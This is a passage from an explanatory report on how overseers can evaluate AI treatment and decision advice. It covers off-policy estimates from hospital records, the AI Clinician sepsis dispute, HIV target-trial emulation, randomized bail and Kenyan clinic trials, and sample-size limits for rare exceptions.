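Off-policy evaluation uses records of past decisions to estimate how a different way of deciding would have done. A committee does a form of this when it compares cities that kept the mask rule with cities that dropped it. Much of the research uses hospital records, because hospitals log what doctors saw and did, and what happened next, for thousands of patients. An overseer can look for patients whose doctors happened to do what an AI system would have advised and see how those patients fared.

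Doctors didn't choose those patients at random, though, and each record contains an outcome only for the treatment the doctor chose. This is the selective labels problem, which came up earlier with the Dane County bail hearings. In diagnosis, if a doctor sends someone with chest pain home without a definitive test, nobody learns whether that person had heart disease. A system scored only on tested patients is therefore scored on the people doctors already suspected. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the idea to 1983 work on "verification bias". Machine-learning researchers formalized it in 2017.

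Some missing outcomes can never be observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies neurological patients whose doctors made treatment decisions that left it unknown whether the patients would have recovered. It scores predictions for these patients separately, against experts' guesses about the outcome. This distinguishes guesses from observed outcomes, but the experts may share the assumptions of the doctors who made the decisions.

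### Counting some patients five times

The standard correction gives extra weight to people who received a treatment that similar people seldom receive. If 20% of similar patients received the advised drug, each of them counts five times, once for themselves and four times for the patients like them who got something else. For N patients, the inverse-propensity estimate is

estimated result of the advice = (1/N) × the sum of (outcome × chance that the advice picks the treatment given ÷ chance that doctors pick it)

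The probability that the doctors would give a treatment is called the propensity. If the advice always names a single treatment, the numerator is 1 for patients who received that treatment and 0 for everyone else.

The hundred invented cities from earlier show that this works. Hospitals cancelled operations in 42% of the cities that kept the mask rule and 28% of those that dropped it, but only because the cities that kept it faced more severe waves.

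| | Cities that kept the rule | Of these, hospitals cancelled | Weight | Weighted cancellations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe wave | 40 of 50 | 20 | 1.25 | 25 |
| Mild wave | 10 of 50 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The weighted total is 30 cancellations in 100 cities, which is the correct figure if every city keeps the rule. The same calculation correctly gives 40 if every city drops it.

Chen and colleagues also divide an advisor's score by the chance of the chosen action, but in their setting the decision maker sets that chance. An analyst with hospital records has to estimate it. If the true chance of a treatment is 20% and the analyst's model puts it at 10%, each patient who received that treatment counts ten times instead of five. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) shows that neural networks can estimate these chances badly on real medical data, and that estimating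 them from the most similar patients worked better.

A doubly robust estimate adds a second model as a safeguard. This model predicts outcomes under the advised action. The analyst averages its predictions over everyone and uses the weighted records only to correct its errors. Suppose the model predicts cancellations in 40% of severe waves under the rule, when the truth is 50%. Its predictions then total 25 cancellations in 100 cities. But 20 of the 40 severe-wave cities that kept the rule had cancellations, 4 more than the model predicted. Each of these cities has a weight of 1.25, so the correction adds 4 × 1.25 = 5 cancellations and brings the estimate back to 30.

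| Estimated cancellations if every city keeps the rule | Correct propensities | Propensities wrongly set at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting alone | 30 | 42 |
| Doubly robust, correct outcome model | 30 | 30 |
| Doubly robust, faulty outcome model | 30 | 33 |

The estimate is correct if either model is correct. But analysts usually build both models from the same records, so a gap in those records can make both wrong.

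### What weighting cannot fix

Weighting requires overlap, meaning that every kind of case must have some chance of receiving the advised treatment. If no city had kept its mask rule in a mild wave, there would be no records of that choice to weight, and the estimate would depend entirely on the outcome model's prediction.

Algorithms that learn treatment advice from records tend to recommend treatments that those records rarely show. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained one on records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively, and many die anyway. Because the records had few examples of minimal treatment to compare with those deaths, the algorithm estimated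 that it might work better.

Hidden confounding is harder to spot. The estimate for the cities was right because the analyst knew how severe each wave was. Without that information, the analyst would give every city a propensity of 50% and get the same misleading figures as before, 42 and 28. No statistical test can show that the records include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Gottesman and colleagues say people who know the disease have to make that judgment.

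An analyst can still estimate how much a hidden influence could change the result. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calculates the worst result consistent with the data if the probabilities of what happens next to a patient could be wrong by a given factor. In a sepsis simulator, one version of the method put a policy's value at 0.53 with no allowance for such error, 0.52 with a factor of 2 and 0.34 with a factor of 4. An overseer can use this method to find how strong a hidden influence would have to be to overturn the conclusion, but not to measure its actual strength.

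Differences between doctors can also help fill in missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) considers settings where cases are assigned to decision-makers more or less at random. A patient whom one doctor leaves untreated might have been treated by the doctor on the next shift, so the second doctor's records provide some information about the first doctor's missing outcomes. But if every doctor would treat a patient the same way, the outcome of the other choice remains unknown.

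### Ten decisions in a row

Doctors treating sepsis repeatedly adjust a patient's intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, but the most important outcome, survival, is known only at the end. To estimate what a full course of advice would have done, an analyst multiplies together the weights from all of these decisions.

If doctors match the advice half the time at each of ten steps, the share of records that match throughout is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. A hospital with 3,855 patients would have about four such records, and the estimate would count each one 1,024 times.

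Analysts describe this loss with the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted patients who would be as informative as the weighted ones. The usual formula is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. If 100 patients have equal weights, it gives 100. If one of them carries as much weight as the other 99 combined, it gives about four. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019) explains that such evaluations are especially prone to small effective samples because every further decision is another chance for the doctor and the advice to disagree. (Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that lead to rewards, in this case survival.)

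Gottesman and colleagues found that, of the 3,855 patients in their test data, an average of only 25 had nonzero weight, meaning they had received exactly the treatment the learned policy advised. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common choice would have matched only 167. The 25 also had unusually short stays in intensive care, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods when the usual stay was 13.

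With so few patients left, the way they were selected can reverse the ranking of policies. On one of the estimators that Gottesman and colleagues tried, never giving fluids or vasopressors scored higher than every other policy, including the doctors' own, because the only records that matched this advice came from patients who had needed neither treatment. Their doubly robust estimates varied less but were inflated by the outcome model, which could value the learned policy at 70 when saving every patient would have been worth about 50 at the usual length of stay.

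Advice that is close to what people already do is much easier to evaluate. If each health department had a 90% chance of matching an AI system's mask advice in any given week, 43% of them would match it for all eight weeks. Gottesman and colleagues recommend sticking to policies close to current practice and to actions that doctors have tried often enough. The drawback is that an overseer gets the most reliable estimates for advice that would change current practice the least.

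### The AI Clinician

The best-known system evaluated this way is the AI Clinician. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) developed it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, using records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at an American teaching hospital. It sorts patients into 750 states and, every four hours, recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. They built 500 versions, chose the one with the best lower confidence bound, and tested it on 79,073 admissions at other hospitals.

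On a scale from −100 (every patient dies) to 100 (every patient survives), the median estimate was 84.5 for the AI Clinician's policy and 56.9 for the doctors'. If the score is read simply as survivors minus deaths per hundred patients, 84.5 would mean about 8 deaths in 100, about half the 16.4% death rate in the test hospitals. Halving deaths with better doses of two familiar treatments would be very surprising, especially since Komorowski and colleagues note that attempts to develop new sepsis treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years.

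They also reported that mortality was lowest among patients who received roughly the recommended doses, and rose as the doses moved further away in either direction. Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski, had already found this U-shaped pattern with a similar policy. It appeared just as clearly when they replaced the advice with random doses or no treatment, so it is close to worthless as evidence for the advice. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, which means that a large gap between the actual dose and almost any modest recommendation is a sign of a very sick patient.

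In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed that in most of the 500 versions, giving nobody any drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment. They argued that the evaluation largely left hard cases out of the system's score. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death lowers the doctors' score, but the record gets almost no weight in the system's score if the system would have acted differently.

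The developers replied a month later in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They explained that the no-drug policy scores well because weighting keeps only the healthiest patients. They said this can't be what raises the AI Clinician's score, because it recommends vasopressors more often than doctors give them. They added that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time.

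The developers are right that their system doesn't simply withhold treatment. But they concede that the method can rank plainly terrible advice above real doctors' decisions, so a high score means little until somebody checks whose records produced it. The 5% figure is useful only for single decisions, because at that rate only one patient in 400 would receive treatment that matched the advice twice in a row.

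Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the system using 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, and showed that it recommended neither treatment for hours while one patient's blood pressure was dangerously low. The developers objected that this was a different model and a single hand-picked case, which seems fair. They also stressed that their own system was "nowhere near ready" to direct treatment. Some later researchers stopped using off-policy estimates. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) presents another sepsis system without one, because a policy of withholding treatment from critical patients could score very well.

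### Sepsis evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Jeter and colleagues also criticized the four-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure can collapse, prompt a dose of vasopressors and recover within one step, and the step's summary then shows a drug given to somebody with normal pressure. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) measured the harm from such summaries, using insulin instead of sepsis drugs. In real intensive-care records, when a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it fell in the same step, the summary reversed their apparent order more than 70% of the time.

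They then trained insulin advisors on data from 30 virtual patients and ran them in the simulator to compare the estimates with the advisors' actual results. With the original timings, the estimates were reasonably accurate. With data grouped into two- or four-hour steps, the estimated results were 1.5 to 3 times as good as the baseline for advisors that actually did no better than it. The simulator may exaggerate the effect, because its patients are simpler than real ones and its decision times were random. But four-hour steps are standard in sepsis research, and Sun and Tang (2026) found in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* that sepsis policies with one- and two-hour steps did best overall.

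Incomplete records are another problem. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) reports that around 72% of patients in one sepsis dataset lacked a full treatment record for the period under study, mostly because they left intensive care early. Patients who leave early have usually improved, so excluding them from the analysis leaves a sicker group.

In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) evaluated a language model. The inverse-propensity formula requires the probability of each recommendation, which free text doesn't provide, so they restricted the model to 25 dose combinations and read off the probability it gave each one. The model, trained to imitate doctors, proposes eight candidates, and a separate program trained on outcomes picks one.

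On 500 patients, the doubly robust estimate for this advisor was 0.214 higher than the doctors' on a scale from −1 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. The effective sample size was 1.9, and one patient carried two-thirds of the total weight. A variant without one of the safeguards scored 1.02, more than any advice could achieve even by saving every patient. Pei and colleagues point to a second estimator that also favored their advisor, but it uses the same outcome model as the first, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They report these weaknesses and say the figures are not changes in mortality.

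In a study at a Beijing hospital, researchers limited the weights by blending each policy with the doctors' usual practice. The estimated gain for 571 patients was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. This estimate is more trustworthy, but it describes a policy closer to usual practice than the advisor they built, and it is consistent with no benefit.

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) instead uses regression to relate outcomes to how far doctors departed from each policy. Besides deaths, it measures outcomes such as how soon patients stopped needing vasopressors. This is a more careful version of the U-shaped comparison, but it has the same weakness if the regression doesn't fully account for what made patients sick.

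Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies from 2016 to 2026 of these systems in healthcare. Only three had tested their system on patients in a prospective trial, and 45 relied entirely on past records.

### "Start treatment unless the count stays above 350"

Records are more useful for advice about one major decision. For years doctors disagreed about the CD4 count at which people with HIV should begin treatment. This count is the number of a type of immune cell in a cubic millimetre of blood, and it falls as the infection progresses. "Start treatment unless the count stays above 350" is a conditional recommendation.

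Statisticians call such advice a dynamic treatment strategy, a rule for what to do at each point given what has happened to the patient so far. Someone whose count never drops below 350 and who never takes the drugs has followed the strategy, so their record still counts, whereas the earlier tally of a hundred recommendations lost every case in which the exception happened. Whether a person who starts treatment at 450 has gone against the advice depends again on how "unless" is read. They have on the strong reading but not on the if-not reading, under which the advice doesn't cover them.

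To compare several strategies, an analyst can describe the randomized trial that would answer the question and then imitate it with existing records. This is called target-trial emulation. Assigning patients to groups is difficult because, on the first day, nearly everyone's record fits every strategy. If the analyst groups patients by when they eventually started treatment, everyone in the late-starting group must have survived long enough to start late, which makes waiting look safer than it is. Cloning, censoring and weighting avoid this bias.

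1. The analyst makes a copy, or clone, of each patient's record for every strategy.
2. The analyst follows each clone until the patient does something its strategy rules out, and then censors it, meaning that nothing later counts.
3. The analyst gives extra weight to the clones that remain, so that they also stand for similar ones that dropped out.

Few patients start treatment on the day a test result arrives, so the strategies need a grace period. *Comparing the effectiveness of multiple dynamic treatment strategies using target trial emulation* cites a three-month period from HIV research. Suppose a patient's count falls below 500 in month 2 and below 350 in month 8, and the patient starts treatment in month 10.

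| Start within three months of the count first falling below | Deadline | The clone |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Month 5 | leaves in month 5, because the patient is still untreated |
| 350 | Month 11 | stays to the end |
| 200 | None yet | leaves in month 10, because the patient has started too soon |

If the patient had died in month 4, the death would have counted under all three strategies, because the record was still consistent with all of them. The weights matter most at the end of the grace period. If 100 similar patients reach the last month untreated and 25 start treatment then, the analyst censors the other 75 clones and counts each of the 25 four times.

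A strategy can allow for partial compliance in the same way, by stating how far a decision can differ from the recommendation and still count as following it. The AI Clinician's developers counted a fluid dose as matching if it was within 10 mL an hour or 10% of the recommendation. A long grace period or a wide tolerance keeps more records in the analysis but makes the question less precise, because the result then describes a mixture of prompt and late starters, or of full and partial doses.

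For the mask rule, the strategy might be to keep the rule in at least 80% of schools and clinics until weekly admissions fall below 200, then drop it within two weeks. Because the analyst compares whole strategies, it no longer matters that masks can themselves push admissions below 200. Ordinary adjustment would bias the estimate, because holding each week's admissions constant would remove part of the masks' effect. *Antiretroviral Therapy and Mortality in Rural South Africa* makes the same point about CD4 counts, which guide treatment and also respond to it, and uses weighting to avoid the problem. For mask rules, the difficulty is finding enough cities with good weekly records.

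HIV researchers had plenty of patients, and they had good overlap because the recommended threshold for starting treatment moved up and down over the years, as *From CD4-Based Initiation to Treating All HIV-Infected Adults Immediately* recounts. In *When to initiate combined antiretroviral therapy to reduce mortality and AIDS-defining illness*, Cain, Logan and colleagues (2011) followed 20,971 people in Europe and the United States whose CD4 counts began at 500 or more, and analyzed the 8,392 whose counts later fell below 500. The table shows the rate of each outcome relative to starting treatment at 500, with 95% intervals.

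| Threshold for starting | Death | AIDS-defining illness or death |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 1.01 (0.84 to 1.22) | 1.38 (1.23 to 1.56) |
| 200 | 1.20 (0.97 to 1.48) | 1.90 (1.67 to 2.15) |

Waiting until 350 was associated with a 38% higher rate of AIDS or death, but not with a clear difference in deaths alone. According to NEJM Clinician, doctors would have to treat 48 people at 500 instead of 350 to prevent one case of AIDS-related illness or death.

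A 2009 study of more than 17,000 North American patients had reached a different answer about deaths. It found a substantially higher risk of death among people who waited until their counts were below 500, according to *When to start antiretroviral treatment?*, a history of the controversy. Critics showed that the study's methods favored early treatment, and an editorial warned that people who chose to start early might have differed in ways nobody had measured. Cain and colleagues acknowledged that hidden confounding could remain in their study too. In 2013, Lundgren, Babiker and colleagues still described treatment above 350 as controversial in *When to start antiretroviral therapy* and argued for better evidence.

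The START trial, reported in 2015, randomly assigned 4,685 people with HIV and CD4 counts above 500 either to begin treatment at once or to wait until their counts fell to 350. Serious illness or death occurred in 1.8% of those who began at once and 4.1% of those who waited. The estimate from records was in the right direction and may have understated the benefit. The comparison is loose, though, because START also counted serious illnesses unrelated to AIDS and its early group began with higher counts. There were 12 deaths in the early group and 21 in the other, too few to show whether Cain and colleagues were right that waiting until 350 made little difference to the risk of death.

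## Randomised trials of giving or withholding advice

The START trial could settle whether early HIV treatment was better because it randomised who started early. An overseer of AI advice can seldom randomise the action itself, because no court will set bail at random for a study. But the overseer can randomise whether the judge sees the advice. The judge still makes every decision, and the cases with and without advice are alike on average, even in unrecorded ways. This removes the hidden confounding that can bias studies of past decisions.

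A trial that randomly gives or withholds advice shows whether people decide better with the advisor than without it, but not whether a particular recommendation was right. Suppose an AI system advises on 100 cases. In 70 the human would have made the same decision anyway, in 20 the human ignores the advice, and in 10 the advice changes the decision, for the better in six cases and for the worse in four. The trial detects a net gain of two good decisions, but not which cases produced it. The 20 ignored recommendations don't affect the result, however good or bad they were.

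Even when a trial shows a clear benefit, the algorithm's advice may not be the cause. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examines a trial with 1,037 students at Georgia State University. About half got specially trained advisors who used an algorithm's warnings about students at risk, and that half had a 7% higher graduation rate after six years. But about two-thirds of the advisors' actions plausibly drew on information unavailable to the algorithm, such as a student's money troubles, so a university that bought only the algorithm might gain nothing. None of the ten other institutions in the same experiment found a significant benefit.

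### The bail hearings in Dane County

The Dane County figures earlier in the report come from a trial of this kind. Researchers randomised the hearings from mid-2017 to 2019 (Imai 2026, *Evaluating AI and Machine Learning Algorithms for Causal Inference*). A computer ran the formula for every case, but the judge saw the result in only about half. The formula scores the defendant's risk of missing court and of committing a new crime, adds a yes-or-no flag for violent crime, and turns these into a recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests.

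| | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and formula both favor release on signature | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Judge and formula both favor cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge releases, formula favors bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge requires bail, formula favors release | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge's decision matched the formula's recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and 69.9% when the judge did not, so the advice raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. An overseer who counted every match as the judge following the advice would overstate its influence more than tenfold. The judge required cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without the advice.

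To find out whether the advice improved these decisions, Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error: releasing somebody who then commits a crime, and requiring cash bail from somebody who would have committed no crime if released. Nobody can observe the second kind because of selective labels. Random assignment gets around this problem, as an invented example shows.

| Per 100 defendants | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
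|---|---|---|
| Released, no new crime | 58 | 60 |
| Released, new crime | 17 | 16 |
| Cash bail | 25 | 24 |

Suppose that N defendants in every 100 would commit no crime if released. Nobody knows N, but it is the same in both groups because chance formed them. The number who faced bail unnecessarily is therefore N − 58 without the advice and N − 60 with it, a fall of two whatever N is. Mistaken releases fall by one, so the advice prevents three errors per 100 cases. In general,

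change in errors = change in (released, new crime) − w × change in (released, no new crime)

where w is the cost of an unnecessary bail relative to a mistaken release. The total number of errors remains unknown in both groups, but an overseer who wants to know whether the advice helps needs only the difference.

The calculation assumes that chance decides which cases get the advice, that every case could fall in either group, and that the advice affects the defendant only through the judge's decision. The last assumption would fail if the judge told defendants their scores and this changed their behavior. The calculation also assumes that one case doesn't affect another, which is why the analysis includes only first arrests.

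The experiment had no group in which the formula decided alone, but Ben-Michael and colleagues can still set limits on how it would have done. Cases where the judge and the formula agree don't affect the comparison. Where the judge released somebody against the formula's recommendation, the defendant's later behavior shows which was right. That leaves the 9.4% of cases in which the judge required bail and the formula would not have, where nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released without it. The judge was right in all of these cases if every defendant would have committed a crime, and wrong in all of them if none would have. The difference between the judge's error rate and the formula's can therefore vary by 2 × 9.4 = 18.8 percentage points. In the group where the judge saw the formula's recommendation, only 7.4% of cases are uncertain in this way. Because the two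 groups are alike, analysts can use data from this group to fill in some of what is missing from the other, which narrows the range to about 15 points.

### What the bail trial found

Showing the judge the formula made no significant difference to either kind of error. The formula alone would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. The data favor the judge over the formula if an unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a crime. At lower ratios, the comparison is unclear. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried ratios from 1:100 to 100:1, and the data did not favor the formula at any of them.

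They also asked the language model Llama 3 to decide the same cases, and it too was harsher than the judge. This result is weak evidence about current models, because Llama 3 was old by 2026 and saw only the formula's inputs. The judge could also draw on the police affidavit and whatever the defense lawyer said about the defendant's job and family.

A search for cases in which the formula did help produced, in effect, a conditional recommendation about the advisor itself, which was to decide without the formula unless the violence flag was present and the other two scores were fairly high. Only about 300 of the 1,891 cases had the flag, and showing the formula only in the cases that met these conditions would have lowered the error rate by about one percentage point.

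These interim results cover around 40% of the cases in the trial. The definition of an error also depends only on what a defendant would do if released. If a defendant would commit a crime with or without cash bail, requiring bail counts as a correct decision even though it would not prevent the crime. In terms of the four-cell table for the mask rule, the method evaluates a choice between two actions using the outcomes of only one.

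Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, raise a different objection to the trial, which had a single judge who saw the scores only in even-numbered cases. Judges try to be consistent, so one who sees a score half the time may give it less attention than one who always sees it. If a judge relied on scores only when they appeared in more than 60% of cases, a trial that showed them in 50% would find no effect, even though showing them every time would have a large one. Judges may also respond less if the advisor warns them too often or makes visible mistakes. A trial could test for this by randomizing how often each judge sees the advice, but that requires many judges.

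### Language models in Kenyan and Nigerian clinics

Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a language model on a much larger scale. Its tool, AI Consult, reads a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice. In a study of about 40,000 visits, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

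Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested whether patients did better with the tool in a randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, which ran on GPT-4o. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

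Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Adjustment could reverse the direction of the estimate because the trial randomised 103 officers rather than thousands of patients, which left the two groups unevenly split across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the tool group and 401 in the other group, and another had 90 and 585. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

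An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, the tool's most serious warnings. The panel rated 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

| What the officer did after a red alert | Share |
|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Did not follow it | 23.2% |

Partly followed advice was by far the most common result here, although it had looked like an awkward special case with the mask rule. The panel considered the officers' responses justified in only 28.4% of cases, so the tool might help patients more if officers used it differently.

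Officers with the tool wrote better notes and received higher ratings for their diagnoses and treatment plans. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) bases its headline on this result. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that a change is easier to attribute to the model when the measure is close to the model's output, but that measures such as deaths matter more to patients. A study in Nigeria gives a reason to be wary of ratings based on notes.

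Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, had 21 health workers in Kano write a care plan for each of 660 patients, read a language model's feedback, and write a second plan. The researchers could therefore compare decisions with and without advice for the same patient, but not how the patient would have fared under each plan, because a physician then examined and treated every patient independently. That physician later rated the two plans without knowing which was which, and academic doctors rated the plans for 59 patients from the written notes.

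| Plans with at least one error | Before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who treated the patients (450 patients) | 64% | 63% |
| The same physicians (the 59 patients) | 93% | 90% |
| Academic doctors reading the notes (the 59 patients) | 63% | 48% |

Only the last row shows a significant improvement. The academic doctors had more training and may have been better judges of long-term risks such as high blood pressure. But the treating physicians had met the patients and knew things that weren't in the notes. The study can't establish which group was right, but it shows that an advisor can impress people who read the notes much more than people who know the case. The health workers said the advice had helped in 95% of visits.

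The health workers followed 34% of the model's recommendations. About 53% of all its recommendations would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of those they followed, so the workers were only slightly better than chance at picking out the good ones. In one case, the model advised confirming that a malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The health worker removed the test from the plan but kept the drug, which shows how following only half of a conditional recommendation can be worse than ignoring it.

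A single recommendation can still be convincing. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda officer named Njeri who credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. Others can check a diagnosis like this, but whether the referral improves the child's life depends on what would have happened without it, and a 14-day follow-up would probably miss any difference.

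### When the model changes after the trial

The Kenyan trial tested GPT-4o as it was in May 2025, and the results came out 13 months later. Agweyu and colleagues call the results a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer models to do better. Running a new trial for every update would be too slow, so *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) works out what can be learned about a new model from an old trial.

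The method compares the output the new model would have given for each patient in the trial with what the doctors saw. It relies on three assumptions.

1. If a model stays silent, the doctor acts as if there were no model, so the outcomes of similar patients without an alert apply.
2. If two models give the same alert, patients do at least as well with the more accurate model, because doctors have more reason to trust it.
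3. If the new model says something that nobody has tried on such patients, the outcome could be anything from the best possible to the worst.

Suppose an old model alerted doctors to the 20 patients in 100 at highest risk, and a more accurate new model would also alert them to the next 10.

| Patients | Old model | New model | Survivors, old | Survivors, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 at low risk | silent | silent | 66.5 | 66.5 |
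| 10 at medium risk | silent | alert | 9 | 0 to 10 |
| 20 at high risk | alert | alert | 16 | 16 to 20 |
| All 100 | | | 91.5 | 82.5 to 96.5 |

The new model could be better or much worse, and most of the uncertainty comes from the 10 patients for whom nobody has tried an alert. If the trial had included a second, less accurate model that alerted doctors to them, and 93% had survived, the lower limit would rise to 91.8, just enough to show that the new model was better than the old one, ignoring sampling error. Chen and Oberst therefore recommend testing several different models in the same trial. This also helps to check assumptions, such as that patients do equally well under two models that both stay silent.

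In the simulation, adopting the most accurate model is a mistake, although it would be simpler. That model is correct for 62.5% of patients, and 48% of patients survive when it is used. Another model is correct for only 47.5%, but 71% survive. Half of the more accurate model's alerts are for obvious cases that doctors are already watching, where an alert adds little.

The method is harder to apply to a language model, because two models almost never give the same advice in the same words. An analyst could sort the advice into categories, such as Penda's three colors, and assume that the wording within each color doesn't matter. A green signal may also differ from giving no advice, since it might reassure an officer who would otherwise have checked again. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release data on 2,000 visits, including the notes, the advice and the outcomes, so others could try a newer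 model on them. For conditional advice, updates are hardest to judge when they add an exception the old model never mentioned, because no one in the trial could have acted on it.

### Rare exceptions need enormous trials

Even a trial with thousands of patients may include very few to whom an exception applies. Many of the plans in Kano were conditional, for example to give a malaria drug only if the test was positive. But the study took place in the dry season, and only about 15 of 575 patients had malaria, so nearly all the evidence concerned what to do when the test was negative.

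To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two failure rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly this many patients in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The Kenyan trial was designed to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. The formula gives about 2,300 patients per group, or 4,600 in total, and the researchers planned for 9,000 to allow for dropouts and for differences between officers. To detect the same effect among patients who fall under an exception, an overseer needs at least 4,600 of those patients.

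| Share of patients who meet the exception | Number in a trial of 9,000 | Trial size needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 46,000 |
| 1% | 90 | 460,000 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 4.6 million |

If an exception applies to 1% of patients, each of the two groups in a trial of 9,000 would include 45 such patients and could expect about one failure among them. The trial could reliably detect dangerous advice for these patients only if the advice raised their failure rate from 2% to around 20%. An advisor could therefore do well in a large trial while being badly wrong about its own exceptions. Rare outcomes cause the same difficulty. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would require more than 100,000 patients.

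Trials need even more patients when people ignore some of the advice. If the advice changes only a quarter of decisions, the average effect is a quarter as large, and the trial needs about 16 times as many patients. An overseer can reduce the number needed by having the system produce advice for every case and hiding it from half of the decision-makers, as in Dane County. Analysts can then compare only the cases in which the advice invoked the exception, whether or not anyone saw it. Researchers can also recruit when the exception is common, such as during the rainy season for malaria advice.

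Comparing only the cases where the exception happened works if the advice can't change whether it happens, as with a patient who already has malaria. If the exception is "unless admissions fall below 200", comparing only the cities where that happened would undo the benefit of random assignment, because masks can lower admissions.

An overseer who checks many exceptions will also find some false alarms. If an advisor uses 20 exceptions and none of them makes any difference, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Imai points out that declaring the comparisons in advance doesn't remove this problem, so the overseer has to set a stricter standard for each comparison.

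### Analysis by assignment and by compliance

Leaving out the patients whose doctors ignored the advice can bias a trial's results. Suppose that an advisor's recommendations have no effect. Half of the patients are very ill and have a 20% chance of treatment failure, and the other half have a 2% chance. Doctors follow the advice for 80% of the very ill patients and 20% of the others. The expected failure rate is then 16.4% among patients whose doctors followed the advice and 11% in the group that received no advice, so the advice would wrongly appear harmful.

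| | Patients | Treatment failures |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor saw the advice and followed it | 500 | 82 (16.4%) |
| Doctor saw the advice and ignored it | 500 | 28 (5.6%) |
| All whose doctor saw the advice | 1,000 | 110 (11%) |
| All whose doctor did not | 1,000 | 110 (11%) |

Analysis by compliance makes the advice appear to triple the failure rate. Analysis by assignment, which compares the last two rows, correctly shows that the advice has no effect. The results differ because doctors were randomly assigned to see the advice but chose when to follow it, for reasons connected with the outcome.

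Analysis by assignment measures the value of supplying advice to people who will sometimes ignore it, which is what a hospital needs to know when deciding whether to buy the system. To estimate how much the advice helps when it changes a decision, an overseer can divide the overall effect by the share of decisions the advice changed. If advice prevents five failures per 1,000 patients and changes a quarter of the decisions, it prevents 20 failures per 1,000 changed decisions. This assumes that advice affects outcomes only through the decisions it changes, and that nobody reacts to it by doing the opposite. In Dane County, the share of decisions changed by the advice would be 5.6%, and dividing by the 75.5% agreement rate instead would make the effect look about 13 times too small.

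The Kenyan trial also reports a "per-protocol" result, which is the same as the result by assignment. The per-protocol analysis excluded only 33 patients, all in the group without the tool. It kept every patient whose officer had ignored a red alert, so it doesn't show how patients would do if officers followed the advice.

### Decisions that happen once

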